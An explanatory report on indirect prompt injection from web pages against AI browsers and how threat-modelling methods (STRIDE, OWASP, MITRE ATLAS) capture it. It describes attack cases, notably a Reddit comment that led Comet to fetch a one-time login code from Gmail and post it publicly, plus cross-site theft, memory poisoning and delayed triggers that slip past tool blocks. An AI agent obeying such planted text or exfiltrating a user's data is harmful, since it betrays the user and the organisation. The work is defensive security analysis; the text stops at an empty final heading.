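# Prompt injection from web pages in organisations' threat models

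## How a web page can give orders to an AI agent, and how threat models are made

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the model's input. In the indirect form, the attacker puts the text in something the model will read, such as a web page, email or document, and the victim is usually someone who asked an innocent question about it.

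The indirect form matters most for AI agents. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as write text. An AI browser, also called an agentic browser, is a web browser or browser extension whose built-in agent reads pages and acts on them for the user. Examples include the browsers ChatGPT Atlas, from OpenAI, and Comet, from Perplexity, and Anthropic's extension Claude in Chrome. The extension has been generally available since August 2026, according to the references in *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), a paper on securing such tools.

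A threat model is a structured account of a system, what can go wrong with it, and what the people responsible will do about it. Whether a security team's threat model covers indirect prompt injection depends partly on how the attack works and partly on who threat modelling methods were originally designed for.

### Why a model cannot reliably separate orders from page text

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and researchers at first assumed the attacker was the user, trying to get a chatbot to break its rules. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of attacks in which someone other than the user writes the prompt, which they named indirect prompt injection. They compared a model reading untrusted text to a computer running a stranger's code. They sorted the harms by adapting existing categories of cyber threat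 and tested the attack on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the Edge browser from a sidebar. Instructions on the page that were invisible to a human reader steered Bing Chat's answers.

A web page can give an agent orders because the underlying model receives all its text as one sequence, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and whatever page the agent has just opened. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from that sequence. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that nothing in this process marks some words as instructions and others as data. His example is a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the tool to approve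 the application, and the line can work because the model receives it together with the recruiter's own instruction.

His title compares prompt injection with an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can fully prevent that attack with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which part of a message is the command, so the database never runs anything that arrives in the data part. Current language models have no separate part for data, and David C thinks it very possible that they will never get an equally complete fix.

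Developers label text to show whether it comes from the user or from a tool, such as a fetched web page. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much these labels affect a model. They wrapped identical passages in different labels and trained simple classifiers to identify the label from the model's internal activations. Because the wording never varied, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. They then ran the classifiers on an ordinary conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of the model's private reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% with the correct label, 83% with no label, and 85% with a label that attributed them to the user. The model was confusing the style of the text with its source, and the label made almost no difference. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from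 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Outsiders can take such measurements only on models with public weights, because they need access to a model's internals, so the strongest closed models of late 2026 may respect labels better. Models also already refuse many injected commands. In one of the same paper's agent tests, plain injected commands succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model but one. But a model may refuse either because it recognises that the text came from a web page and carries no authority, or because the text resembles attacks from its training. The second kind of refusal gives little protection against an attack with unfamiliar wording. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that separators and role labels are useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. OpenAI, which sells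 an AI browser, wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

### "Summarise this page", step by step

Suppose an employee opens a public discussion thread at work and asks an AI browser to summarise it.

The browser first reads the page, normally in the version that the site shows to that employee. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven AI browsers in January and February 2026. All seven could work from a user's personalised version of a page, and all took in text that the user had not scrolled to. Two of them, ChatGPT Atlas and Claude's Chrome extension, also picked up page elements that a human visitor cannot see.

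Next the browser passes the page to the model. Firefox makes this step visible, because its summarise button writes a message into the chat window that contains the tab's title, the text of the page and the request for a summary. Any text an attacker has put on the page is then in the same message as the employee's request. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an attacker who owns the page from one who can only post on it, for instance in a comment. The second is harder for an employer to deal with, because the employee may be on a reputable site.

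When Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Firefox, its model could summarise a page but not act on it. An injected order could still falsify the summary. More capable products run in a loop. *Threat Modeling Agentic AI Web Browsers*, a talk by Onofri (2025) for the web standards body W3C, describes the loop as plan, act, observe and plan again. The agent inspects the page through screenshots or the browser's structured copy of it, picks a step, clicks or types, and looks at the result. If the model mistakes a sentence on the page for an order, that sentence can affect every later turn of the loop.

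The agent then acts as the employee. OpenAI writes that in Atlas's agent mode, the agent clicks and types in the browser "just as you would". That includes working in the employee's logged-in sessions. In a logged-in session, a website accepts the browser's requests as the user's own because the user has signed in, so the company's mail or personnel system treats the agent's clicks as the employee's.

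In ordinary browsing, the same-origin policy stops a script on one website from reading another site's data. If an employee has a bank's site and a hostile site open at the same time, the hostile page cannot read the bank's page.

An agent can move data between sites without breaking the same-origin policy, because the policy governs scripts and the agent behaves like a person who reads one page and types into the next. Wang and colleagues point out that data from an earlier page stays in the agent's interaction history, the running record of what it has read and done, and that the agent may write this data into a later page from a different site. This can happen without an attacker. If a page displays part of another site in an embedded frame, an agent that summarises everything in view and writes the summary into a text box on the page has moved data from one site to the other. When there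 is an attacker, Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. They carried out a full theft of data across sites on Atlas in agent mode. For Chrome with Gemini, Claude's extension and Comet, they showed that the preconditions for such a theft existed, but they had no working injection and had not set out to develop sophisticated ones.

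*Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes an August 2025 demonstration of a complete attack on Comet, Perplexity's browser. They reported it for Brave, which makes a competing browser. The attacker's instructions were in a comment on a Reddit post. When the user clicked Comet's button to summarise the page, the agent opened the user's Perplexity account page, read the email address there, requested a one-time login code, and fetched the code from Gmail, where the user was already signed in. It then posted the address and code as a reply to the comment, where the attacker could read them. The user did nothing after the first click. Perplexity patched the flaw before publication, but Brave later found the patch incomplete.

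Security people call the last step exfiltration, which means moving data to a place an attacker can read. In this case the data left in a public reply, but a web form or an email would also have worked. So when a team lists the ways data could leave, it has to include every place where the agent can write.

### Four questions, a drawing and an entry

Most modern threat modelling follows four questions that Adam Shostack, a security consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, worked out between 2006 and 2014. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, puts them roughly like this:

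1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. How will we respond to each problem?
4. How well did we do the work?

Teams often answer the first question with a data-flow diagram, a drawing of a system's processes, data stores and outside parties, and of the data that passes between them. Stellar's *How do we model threats?*, a guide for software developers, adds that the team should record areas of control and the places where one part of the system assumes it can trust another. A line across the drawing where data passes between parts that deserve different degrees of trust is a trust boundary. For the employee's request, the flows look like this:

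| Flow | What passes | Trust boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Public page to browser | Page text, including strangers' comments | Yes, and a familiar one |
| Browser to model | The request and the page text together | Easy to miss, because both ends belong to the product |
| Model to browser | The next action to take | Easy to miss, for the same reason |
| Browser to signed-in sites | Requests that the sites accept as the employee's | Yes |
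| Browser to any page that takes input | Form entries, replies, messages | Yes, and data can leave here |

An ordinary diagram goes wrong at the second and third rows. If a team draws the AI browser as a single box, the diagram has no arrow between browser and model, so nothing prompts the team to ask what data passes between them. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* tells teams to treat prompt assembly as a separate security boundary, and to rate as high-risk by default any boundary where outside data can influence prompts, memory or actions.

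Once the drawing is done, the team works through it asking the second question, often with a checklist such as STRIDE, which lists six types of threat. A threat here is an action that can cause harm. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* gives the example of a programming interface that lets anyone connect and run commands without logging in. Shostack lists four responses to the third question: reducing a risk, eliminating it by changing or dropping the feature, accepting it, or transferring it to someone else. The fourth question began as a mechanical check that the team had a diagram, had found threats and had filed tickets, and it grew into a review of whether the work was worth the effort.

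Threat modelling produces an entry for each threat, which records the path of the attack, the assets at stake, a rating, the controls and an owner. "Prompt injection" is too vague to rate or assign. "Text in a public comment causes an employee's AI browser to read company mail and post it in a reply" describes a path, and a team could put a control at each step. The entry should also state the residual risk, which is what remains once the controls are in place. A team can hope to bring that risk close to zero for most software flaws. For prompt injection, David C advises assuming that some risk will always remain and keeping language models out of any system that cannot tolerate it.

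### Builder, employer, site owner

An organisation may build an AI agent, employ people who use one that another company built, or run a website that other people's agents read. A large bank probably does all three, with different teams responsible for each.

A builder can change the agent's design, including how the prompt is put together, which tools the model can call and when the user has to confirm an action. An employer can change little of this, even though the agent can reach the employer's mail, files and sessions. The employer also can't easily find out how the product works. Roesner and Kohlbrenner often could not establish whether an AI browser was unable to do something or had declined to do it. The difference matters a lot for a threat model, because a well-phrased injection may overcome a refusal but can't give the browser a capability it lacks.

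A website may carry a commenter's attack to its visitors' agents, and some site owners write instructions to agents themselves. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) sorts injected text from the public web by who put it there: the site's operator, contributors such as people posting job advertisements, or users leaving comments. Some of the text was meant to protect content from AI systems or to detect bots. The older way to turn automated visitors away is robots.txt, a file that lists what they may fetch, but compliance is voluntary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agent products, reports Perplexity's argument that an assistant fetching a page at a user's request works just like a human assistant and may ignore the file. It also records that Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself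 as an agent. A site that cannot tell agents from customers will struggle to show agents separately in its data-flow diagram.

Threat modelling developed mainly around the people who build a system. Shostack, in *Who Are “We”?*, recounts that the methods took shape inside Microsoft, for product teams who knew their systems well and could consult the code or the colleagues who wrote it. The "we" in the four questions was the product team. For people who had no part in making a system, he proposes a different set: what have they delivered, how will it hurt us, can we protect ourselves, and should we even use it? He had in mind people with less technical skill, such as the owner of a smart lock whose abusive partner also has the password. A corporate security team has the skill but lacks knowledge of the product. His last question suits such a team well, because declining to use an AI browser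 is one of the few decisions it fully controls.

Guidance for AI systems is still written mainly for the people building them. Microsoft's advice is to understand "the system you're actually building", including how it assembles prompts and memory, which tools it can invoke and where it enforces human approval. An employer assessing Comet from its public documentation would have struggled to work out much of this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found no safety evaluations specific to Comet, no third-party testing, and no documented means of containing it beyond measures against prompt injection.

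## What STRIDE and similar methods find in an AI browser

STRIDE is the checklist security teams most often use for the second of the four questions, what can go wrong. Shostack + Friends Blog's *State of Threat Modeling 2024-2025* reports that 88% of survey respondents use it. According to *Threat Modelling from First Principles* (2025), Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg published it at Microsoft in 1999, more than twenty years before the term "prompt injection" existed. A team that works through STRIDE carefully will find much of the harm a hostile web page can do through an AI browser, but it can still miss the cause, which is that the model may follow instructions in the page's text.

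### How a team uses the six letters

Each letter names a threat, and each threat breaks a property that a secure system should have. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, in *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article by four Microsoft security staff, match the threats to properties and to the parts of a data-flow diagram that they can affect:

| Threat | Meaning | Property it breaks | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
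| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | Authentication | Outside parties, processes |
| Tampering | Changing data or code | Integrity | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Repudiation | Denying an action | Non-repudiation | Outside parties, processes |
| Information disclosure | Exposing data to the wrong people | Confidentiality | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | Availability | Processes, data stores, data flows |
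| Elevation of privilege | Doing something without permission | Authorisation | Processes |

The last column came from experience. In a 2007 Microsoft post, *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling?*, the Windows engineer Larry Osterman recalls that teams at first held big meetings where they checked every part of the diagram against every STRIDE letter. This was haphazard, and they came to see that some combinations make no sense. For instance, a data store only holds data, so it has no privileges for an attacker to raise. In the resulting method, STRIDE-per-element, a team takes one element at a time and considers only the threats that apply to it.

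Hernan and colleagues also warn that threats often appear only when someone joins two systems, because this breaks an assumption that one of them relied on. An AI browser breaks the webmail site's assumption that a person is clicking.

### The letters applied to a simple AI browser

The following analysis is original to this report and uses the 2006 chart. An employee who is signed in to the company's webmail asks an AI browser to summarise a public discussion page. An attacker's comment on the page makes the agent open the mail, copy a message and post it as a reply.

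The diagram has five elements: the employee, the public page and the mail site are outside parties, and the agent and the model server are processes. The agent exchanges data in both directions with each of the other four, which makes eight flows. The chart lists two threats for each outside party, six for each process and three for each flow, so the team has 42 combinations to consider.

**Spoofing.** The obvious checks find no problem, because the page comes from the site in the address bar and the mail site has correctly identified the employee's session. The spoofing happens only inside the model's input, where the stranger's comment passes for the employee's wishes and there is no login to check. A team that considers fake pages may find a related attack. *LoginTrap* (2026) studies phishing-style pages aimed at web agents.

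**Tampering.** For the flow from page to agent, a team would consider whether someone could change the page in transit, see that the connection is encrypted, and move on. This misses the attack, because the site accepts the attacker's comment and delivers it unchanged. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the attacker needs no access to the channel between user and agent, only a place to put content that the agent will read. Looking for tampering does help the team find some of the later damage, such as a falsified summary or a new forwarding rule in the mail account.

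**Repudiation.** When the agent opens the message, the mail site's log shows the employee opening it. The employee can truthfully deny doing so, but the company can't confirm this from the log. A team that notices this will want logs that separate the agent's clicks from the employee's, which help an investigation but don't stop the attack.

A team is most likely to notice a problem under **information disclosure**. The agent has read the mail and can type into a reply box on a public page, so confidential data can leak through that box. The team should also notice that, even without an attacker, mail text goes to the model server, which usually belongs to the vendor.

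**Denial of service.** Text on the page could make the agent repeat the same steps without making progress or abandon the task. For most employers this is a nuisance.

**Elevation of privilege** is the STRIDE category closest to the attack itself. A stranger who is only allowed to post a comment gains the use of the employee's access to company mail. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) compares this kind of hijacking to arbitrary code execution, in which an attacker runs any commands they like on someone else's machine. It compares a milder attack, in which the page only changes the outcome of the task, to altering one value in a running program.

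An experienced team might get from there to the cause. *Threat Trees* (Shostack, 2014) breaks each STRIDE threat down into the ways it can happen. Under elevation of privilege, it includes input that alters a program's control flow and failures of the same-origin policy. But its examples of altered control flow are memory-corruption bugs, and its remedies include validating input, which is hard to do for ordinary prose. In the AI browser, no permission check has failed, because the mail site accepted the employee's login and the employee allowed the agent to use the mail. Security engineers call an agent in this position a confused deputy, meaning a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its legitimate authority.

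STRIDE's categories cover the consequences of prompt injection fairly well, but none of the 42 combinations is about a process obeying the text that arrives in a data flow. For a data flow, the chart covers an attacker who changes, reads or blocks the data, but not one who writes the data and lets it arrive as normal.

The choice of letter also affects what the team does next, because each letter is associated with a type of control. If a team files the attack under tampering, it may choose encryption and digital signatures, which would not stop the attack because the attacker's comment would still arrive intact. If it uses elevation of privilege instead, it will look at what the agent is allowed to do, and narrower permissions would limit the damage. A team that has to pick one letter should therefore pick elevation of privilege. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review that reinterprets the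 letters for language models, allows one risk to have several letters. Hernan and colleagues tell teams not to get too hung up on terminology, which is sensible once somebody has written the threat down, but with prompt injection the danger is that nobody will record it at all.

### Is the method at fault, or the diagram?

Microsoft itself argues in its 2026 guidance that AI breaks the assumptions behind older threat modelling methods, which developed around deterministic software that follows known code paths and gives predictable outputs. Ordinary software treats untrusted input as data, while a generative model can treat it as a command. Microsoft adds that developers train models to be helpful and compliant, and that tools and memory let one failure spread quickly to other components. It concludes that the resulting attack surfaces "do not map cleanly to classic threat models".

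*Securing Agentic AI* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) similarly argues that STRIDE treats a system's architecture as static and can't represent an agent's reasoning. The static assumption appears in the 2007 post, which holds that any given data-flow diagram has a fixed set of threats. An AI browser chooses which sites to open as it works, so some of its data flows don't exist when the team draws the diagram. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, by the consultancy Bishop Fox, attributes the problem to the roles that a diagram assigns. An agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor all at once, and may be a trusted insider to one component and a hostile outsider to another.

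The opposing view is that teams have been drawing the wrong diagram. In *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, written for the security firm NCC Group, Brauchler (2024) argues that AI systems do not necessarily need new security practices, provided that the team treats the model as a potential attacker. He justified this in a conference talk, *When Guardrails Aren't Enough* (Brauchler, 2025), by arguing that a model deserves only as much trust as the least trusted input it receives. He has teams replace the model in the diagram with a malicious person and see what that person could reach. They also draw a grid of the model's input sources against its output destinations, and look for a source that an attacker can write to and a destination that the attacker wants.

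Both exercises work well on the browser in the example. If a malicious person takes the place of the model server, that person chooses every click in the employee's mail and every word the agent posts. In the grid, the public page is a source that anyone can write to. It leads to the summary, where the attacker can mislead the employee, to the mail site, where the attacker can act as the employee, and to the reply box, where the attacker can collect the stolen data. The team doesn't have to model the agent's reasoning, because it assumes the worst about the result. This answers most of Zambare and colleagues' complaint. The team can also handle the changing flows by drawing one element for "any site where the employee is signed in" instead of a single mail site.

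Microsoft's point about input and instructions is a stronger objection to STRIDE than unpredictability is, because the whole per-element chart is based on the assumption that a flow carries data. Unpredictability makes an AI browser harder to test and its risks harder to rate, but a team listing threats only has to decide whether something could happen.

Some older diagramming habits make prompt injection easier to miss. Hernan and colleagues let analysts merge similar elements that share a technology and sit inside the same trust boundary. A browser and a language model are different technologies, but a team that sees them as one vendor's product can easily merge them. Hernan and colleagues also discuss flows that stay entirely within a trust boundary. In theory these could be ignored, but in practice anything can fail, so they give them lower priority than exposed flows. In an AI browser,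 that reasoning would put the flow from browser to model, where the page's text joins the employee's request, near the bottom of the list.

A better diagram helped a lot in one case. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied STRIDE to OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer and can control its files, browser and stored passwords. They drew its data flows and examined three trust boundaries. At each one, they identified the attacker-controlled data that crosses it, the privileged operation that follows, and the component between the two. In this way they found that untrusted text could enter the prompt builder, the code that assembles the model's input. They classified this as tampering, but had to split that category in two because an auditor looking for unsafe tool commands would not catch unsafe prompts.

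Zhang and colleagues turned their categories into rules for automatic code scanners and tested them on 217 held-out published security advisories. The share that one scanner, Semgrep, detected rose from 21.7% to 66.8%. However, they left out failures that depend on the model's own judgement. An audit like theirs can establish that page text reaches the prompt unchecked, but not whether the model will follow instructions in it. Their three questions are also an addition to STRIDE, and one of them, what privileged operation follows once the data has crossed the boundary, is very close to asking whether the text can act as an instruction.

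In a trial at a small company, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, compared three threat modelling methods designed for AI. They studied a system that reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports for them. Its diagram had ten processes, three of which used language models, and 27 data flows. The researchers applied each method to the same four processes. One method gives the analyst lists of STRIDE threats for groups of assets such as data and models. Another starts from attacks on datasets, models and inputs. The third adds prompts and trained models to the diagram as assets and draws on outside catalogues of attacks. All three found some threats specific to generative AI, but the threats differed between methods. The methods gave limited help with risks from the software supply chain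 and with security problems involving people.

The methods differed in both what they put in the diagram and which threats they listed, so the trial can't separate the effect of one from the effect of the other. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues also cite two earlier studies that suggest diagrams have limits. In one, analysts using STRIDE tended to miss threats. In the other, written descriptions of a system and its threats were sometimes more useful than data-flow diagrams for checking whether an analysis was complete.

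Shostack, who co-wrote the 2006 article, takes a position between the two camps. In *PHANTOM-B*, Shostack (2026) argues that data-flow diagrams need no extension for language models and that STRIDE still applies to the whole system. For the parts that contain a language model, he adds a second checklist of eight threats, starting with prompt injection. His company sells threat modelling training, so he has an interest in new checklists, but he also has more reason than most to defend STRIDE.

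The diagram is therefore necessary but probably not sufficient. A team that draws the prompt as a separate element, with page text flowing into it, has a good chance of finding prompt injection. The chance is better if somebody has to ask of every flow into the model, "what happens if the model obeys this?" Microsoft's guidance is compatible with this approach. Although it criticises older methods, its first practical step is to map where untrusted data enters the system.

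PASTA, the Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis, is a longer method with seven stages that centre on business risk and the attacker's point of view. One advantage here is that a team thinking about how an attacker would get at company mail might think of the browser without a STRIDE category to prompt them. Zambare and colleagues object that PASTA assumes fixed data flows and attacker goals known in advance. Assuming known goals does little harm in this case, since company mail is an easy goal to predict, but assuming fixed data flows causes the same trouble as in STRIDE. Their objection comes from earlier literature, and they did not try PASTA on the agent they built.

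### Adding a letter, or changing what the letters mean

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct fix to STRIDE. It adds a category, A, for attacks specific to AI agents, which covers prompt injection, unsafe use of tools and subversion of the agent's reasoning. For an AI browser, this removes the main weakness of the worked analysis, because a team that goes through the letters now has to consider injection by name. However, the category is broad, and a team that writes only "A" beside the agent still has to work out which page could carry the injected text and where the data would go.

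ASTRIDE is also a piece of software. Three image-reading models list the threats in a diagram, and a language model combines their answers. Bandara and colleagues generated about 1,200 diagrams automatically, used two-thirds of them to train the image-reading models, and kept the rest for validation and testing. Their evaluation consists of training curves, which they acknowledge show signs of overfitting, and a few sample outputs. They don't report how many threats the system finds or how many it gets wrong. In one sample, the diagram had a component labelled as the prompt processor, and a model flagged prompt injection before any special training. Training added two other threats to its list. The samples therefore do little to show that the software would help with a diagram that leaves out the prompt.

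*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) keeps STRIDE's six letters but changes their meanings. (An earlier method by Mauri and Damiani, from 2021, has the same name.) Spoofing becomes impersonation of a model, tampering becomes poisoning of training data, and information disclosure becomes the recovery of training data by repeated queries. Elevation of privilege becomes "alignment bypass", which means getting past the model's safety training. The paper puts prompt injection in this category, which agrees with the best fit in the worked analysis. But its example for the category is a user typing a jailbreak into a chatbot, which could lead a team to focus on the user instead of the web page. The new meanings also leave less room for ordinary threats, such as a changed forwarding rule in a mail account, which is still tampering but doesn't involve training data.

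Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's main result is a fall in attack success from 80% to 15% after they added defences. They tested a customer-service chatbot for a fictional company, running in a sandbox on Llama-3-8b, a small open model. The chatbot looked up documents and took in customers' emails. The researchers wrote 50 attack prompts, ten in each of five categories, and ran each one three times, for 150 runs. An attack succeeded if the chatbot left its assigned role, revealed its hidden instructions or produced prohibited content. Two reviewers judged the answers and settled disagreements by discussion. The researchers then stripped the formatting code out of retrieved documents, put markers around the text of emails, and tested again.

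Only one of the five categories, injection through retrieved documents, resembles an attack from a web page. Its success rate fell from 75% to 10% on ten prompts. These percentages are presumably rounded, since thirty runs can't produce exactly 75%. The paper doesn't describe rewriting the attacks to get around the new defences, as a real attacker would. Even at 10%, someone who can post on many public pages gets many tries. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz name the single sandbox test as a main limitation.

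The fall is also stronger evidence about the two defences than about the framework, because a developer could strip formatting and mark off emails without having heard of STRIDE-AI. To find out whether the new letters help, someone would have to give the same diagram to teams using STRIDE-AI and teams using plain STRIDE, then compare the threats they list. Neither the STRIDE-AI paper nor the ASTRIDE paper reports such a comparison.

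## What AI threat catalogues and official guidance say

A team that overlooks prompt injection when working through STRIDE can still find it in a catalogue of AI threats. The main catalogues all list it, including the indirect form. They have much less on agents working inside an employee's logged-in sessions, the situation that should worry an employer most, and a company can't use any of them to work out how big its own risk is.

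### OWASP's two top-ten lists

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit community best known for its ranked list of security flaws in web applications, and it now publishes similar lists for AI. OWASP (2026) released the latest *Top 10 for LLM Applications* in August, for developers, architects, security teams and chief information security officers. Prompt injection ranks first, as it did in the 2025 edition. According to Invicti, a security testing company, the ranking is still based mainly on a community vote, although OWASP compared the vote with data on real incidents for the first time.

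CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* summarises the 2026 entry as covering untrusted input that alters the model's instructions, either directly or through content the model retrieves. A web page that an AI browser opens is retrieved content, so the entry includes prompt injection from web pages. Invicti adds that OWASP widened the entry to include injections that cross between media, injections that persist in an agent's memory, and the greater damage an injection can do when the model can act.

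The entry on excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third, may be more useful for an AI browser. An SC Media article produced with OWASP describes excessive agency as the risk from giving an AI system more functionality, permissions or autonomy than it needs. An agent only has to read a page to summarise it. An AI browser in agent mode can often also type into forms, open the employee's mail and take several steps without asking, so it has more of all three than the task needs. An employer that can't change the model may still be able to reduce some of this excess.

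Another OWASP entry, hidden context exposure, covers material that includes the developer's standing instructions to the model. A vendor might use these instructions to tell the model to ignore commands in web pages. OWASP advises developers not to make hidden context the only control over what a system is authorised to do. An employer can therefore ask the vendor what else would prevent the agent from sending the mail if the model disregarded its instructions.

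OWASP has a separate list for AI systems that take actions, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Its first entry is Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01). The security company Aikido summarises this as an attacker using malicious text to change an agent's objectives or decisions, and says the text may be in sources such as web content, emails, PDFs and meeting invitations.

Other entries cover the consequences. Fidelis Security describes ASI02, tool misuse, as an agent using a permitted tool in a way that nobody intended. Posting company mail in a public reply box would qualify. ASI03, identity and privilege abuse, most closely matches the problem of logged-in sessions, because the agent acts with access inherited from the employee. A falsified summary could come under ASI09, which FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* lists as Human-Agent Trust Exploitation.

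One attack from a web page can therefore match four entries on the same list. A team that opens a separate record for each entry may send the goal hijack to its AI specialists and the identity problem to whoever manages passwords, leaving nobody responsible for the whole attack path. It would do better to write one record for the path and note the OWASP numbers beside it.

The agentic list also introduces the principle of least agency, which means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for a safe, bounded task. This goes further than the older principle of least privilege. For example, an employee may have good reasons to let an agent read company mail for one task and public forums for another, which justifies both permissions. A team applying least agency could still forbid the agent to do both in the same task.

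In September, OWASP announced that it had been given the Agent Control Standard and would use it to extend its guidance towards enforcement while an agent is running. In the announcement, Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, said security has to start by "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled". This is similar to Brauchler's advice to draw the model as a malicious person.

### Tracing the attack through MITRE ATLAS

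MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It follows the design of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks, and groups techniques by the attacker's aim at each stage, such as gaining initial access or stealing data. MITRE ATLAS (2026), in its July release (version 2026.07), covers the web-page attack in more detail than either OWASP list. Suppose again that a stranger's comment on a public page makes an AI browser leak company mail. A team could match the steps to ATLAS entries like this:

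| Step | ATLAS technique | Identifier | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker posts the comment | Stage Capabilities | AML.T0079 | Realized |
| The agent opens the page | Drive-by Compromise | AML.T0078 | Demonstrated |
| The model follows the comment | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | AML.T0051.001 | Demonstrated |
| The agent reads company mail | Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools | AML.T0085.001 | Demonstrated |
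| The agent posts the mail as a reply | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | AML.T0086 | Realized |

In an ordinary drive-by compromise, visiting a web page is enough to infect a computer. ATLAS also applies the term when an agent encounters an injection while retrieving information from the web for a user. It links the entry to the ATT&CK technique of the same name, so a monitoring team can record web injection alongside attacks it already tracks. Detection methods don't transfer as easily, because the older attack delivers code, while an injected comment is ordinary prose. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) also describes an October release with new AI-focused techniques for company networks.

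A comment on a reputable site fits the catalogue a little awkwardly. In a note on a related technique, MITRE distinguishes text that an attacker submits through the victim's own public-facing application, which belongs under AML.T0093, from text on a website that the attacker controls, which may be a drive-by compromise. A comment on a third party's forum is neither, although the general definition of drive-by compromise is broad enough to include it. A team that reads "attacker-controlled website" might wrongly conclude that blocking suspicious domains will deal with the threat.

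AML.T0100, AI Agent Clickbait, explicitly mentions AI browsers. It covers deceptive pages that bait an agent into clicking buttons, copying code or visiting particular pages. In the worst case, the agent runs malicious code on the user's computer. AML.T0080.000 is also relevant if the AI browser keeps memory between sessions. It covers injections that plant instructions in that memory, so a page an employee visited on Monday could affect a task on Friday.

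The maturity column grades the evidence that a technique works. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced the grades. Feasible, the lowest, means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, Demonstrated means that it has worked in a realistic exercise, and Realized means that real attackers have used it. In the July release, prompt injection as a whole is graded Realized, but the indirect form is graded only Demonstrated. A team that copies the general entry's grade into its record would overstate what MITRE concluded about web pages. The grade also reflects evidence from anywhere in the world and does not show how often attackers will try the technique on a particular company.

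ATLAS has little on the logged-in session. Two entries from June 2026 cover session cookies, the small files that keep a browser signed in, but both describe an attacker who steals the cookie and uses it in another browser. The attacker in the example doesn't need to steal a cookie, because the agent is already working in the logged-in session. The nearest entry is AML.T0112.000, Local AI Agent, which includes AI-driven browsers and warns that anyone who controls the agent effectively gains its level of access.

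### What ATLAS recommends

The most relevant ATLAS mitigation is AML.M0030, which restricts what an agent may do once untrusted data has reached the model. MITRE suggests then blocking the automatic use of tools or asking the user to confirm each use. An AI browser reads untrusted data on almost every page, so applying this literally would require the user to confirm nearly every click. AML.M0029, on human approval, makes this more practical by matching oversight to the consequences of the action. A company might let the agent scroll and read freely but require approval before it sends, posts or buys anything.

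The catalogue also lists a technique, AML.T0094, that can get around AML.M0030. The attacker's instruction tells the model to wait for a later event, such as the user's next request. Some agents block tools only during the turn in which the untrusted text arrives, so the block may have ended by then. Buyers of an AI browser with this kind of protection therefore have reason to ask how long the restriction lasts.

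AML.M0027, which covers agents that represent a single user, advises least privilege and says the agent should not have permissions that the user lacks. An AI browser working in an employee's session meets the second condition but can still leak everything the employee can read. Least privilege would help more, but only if the product lets the employer give the agent fewer rights than the employee has.

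The logging mitigation, AML.M0024, calls for a record of the agent's intermediate steps, tool use and identity. Such a record would help the employee in the STRIDE example, who could not prove that the agent had opened the message. The user training mitigation is less helpful. It covers deepfakes, phishing and the risks to developers from malicious AI components, but not how employees should decide which pages to give to an agent.

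D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, connects attacks to defences through the parts of a system that both involve. Its page for indirect prompt injection, *Indirect*, lists no such parts yet, so a team can't follow the links from the attack to countermeasures.

*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with companies including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Lloyds helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than ten mitigations. ATLAS now has monthly releases, so a threat-model entry should record which version the team used. The project also produced code for rehearsing attacks, and its first scenarios were prompt injections against organisations' chatbots. A team that wants to rehearse an attack on an AI browser would probably have to adapt these scenarios or write its own.

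### British and American government guidance

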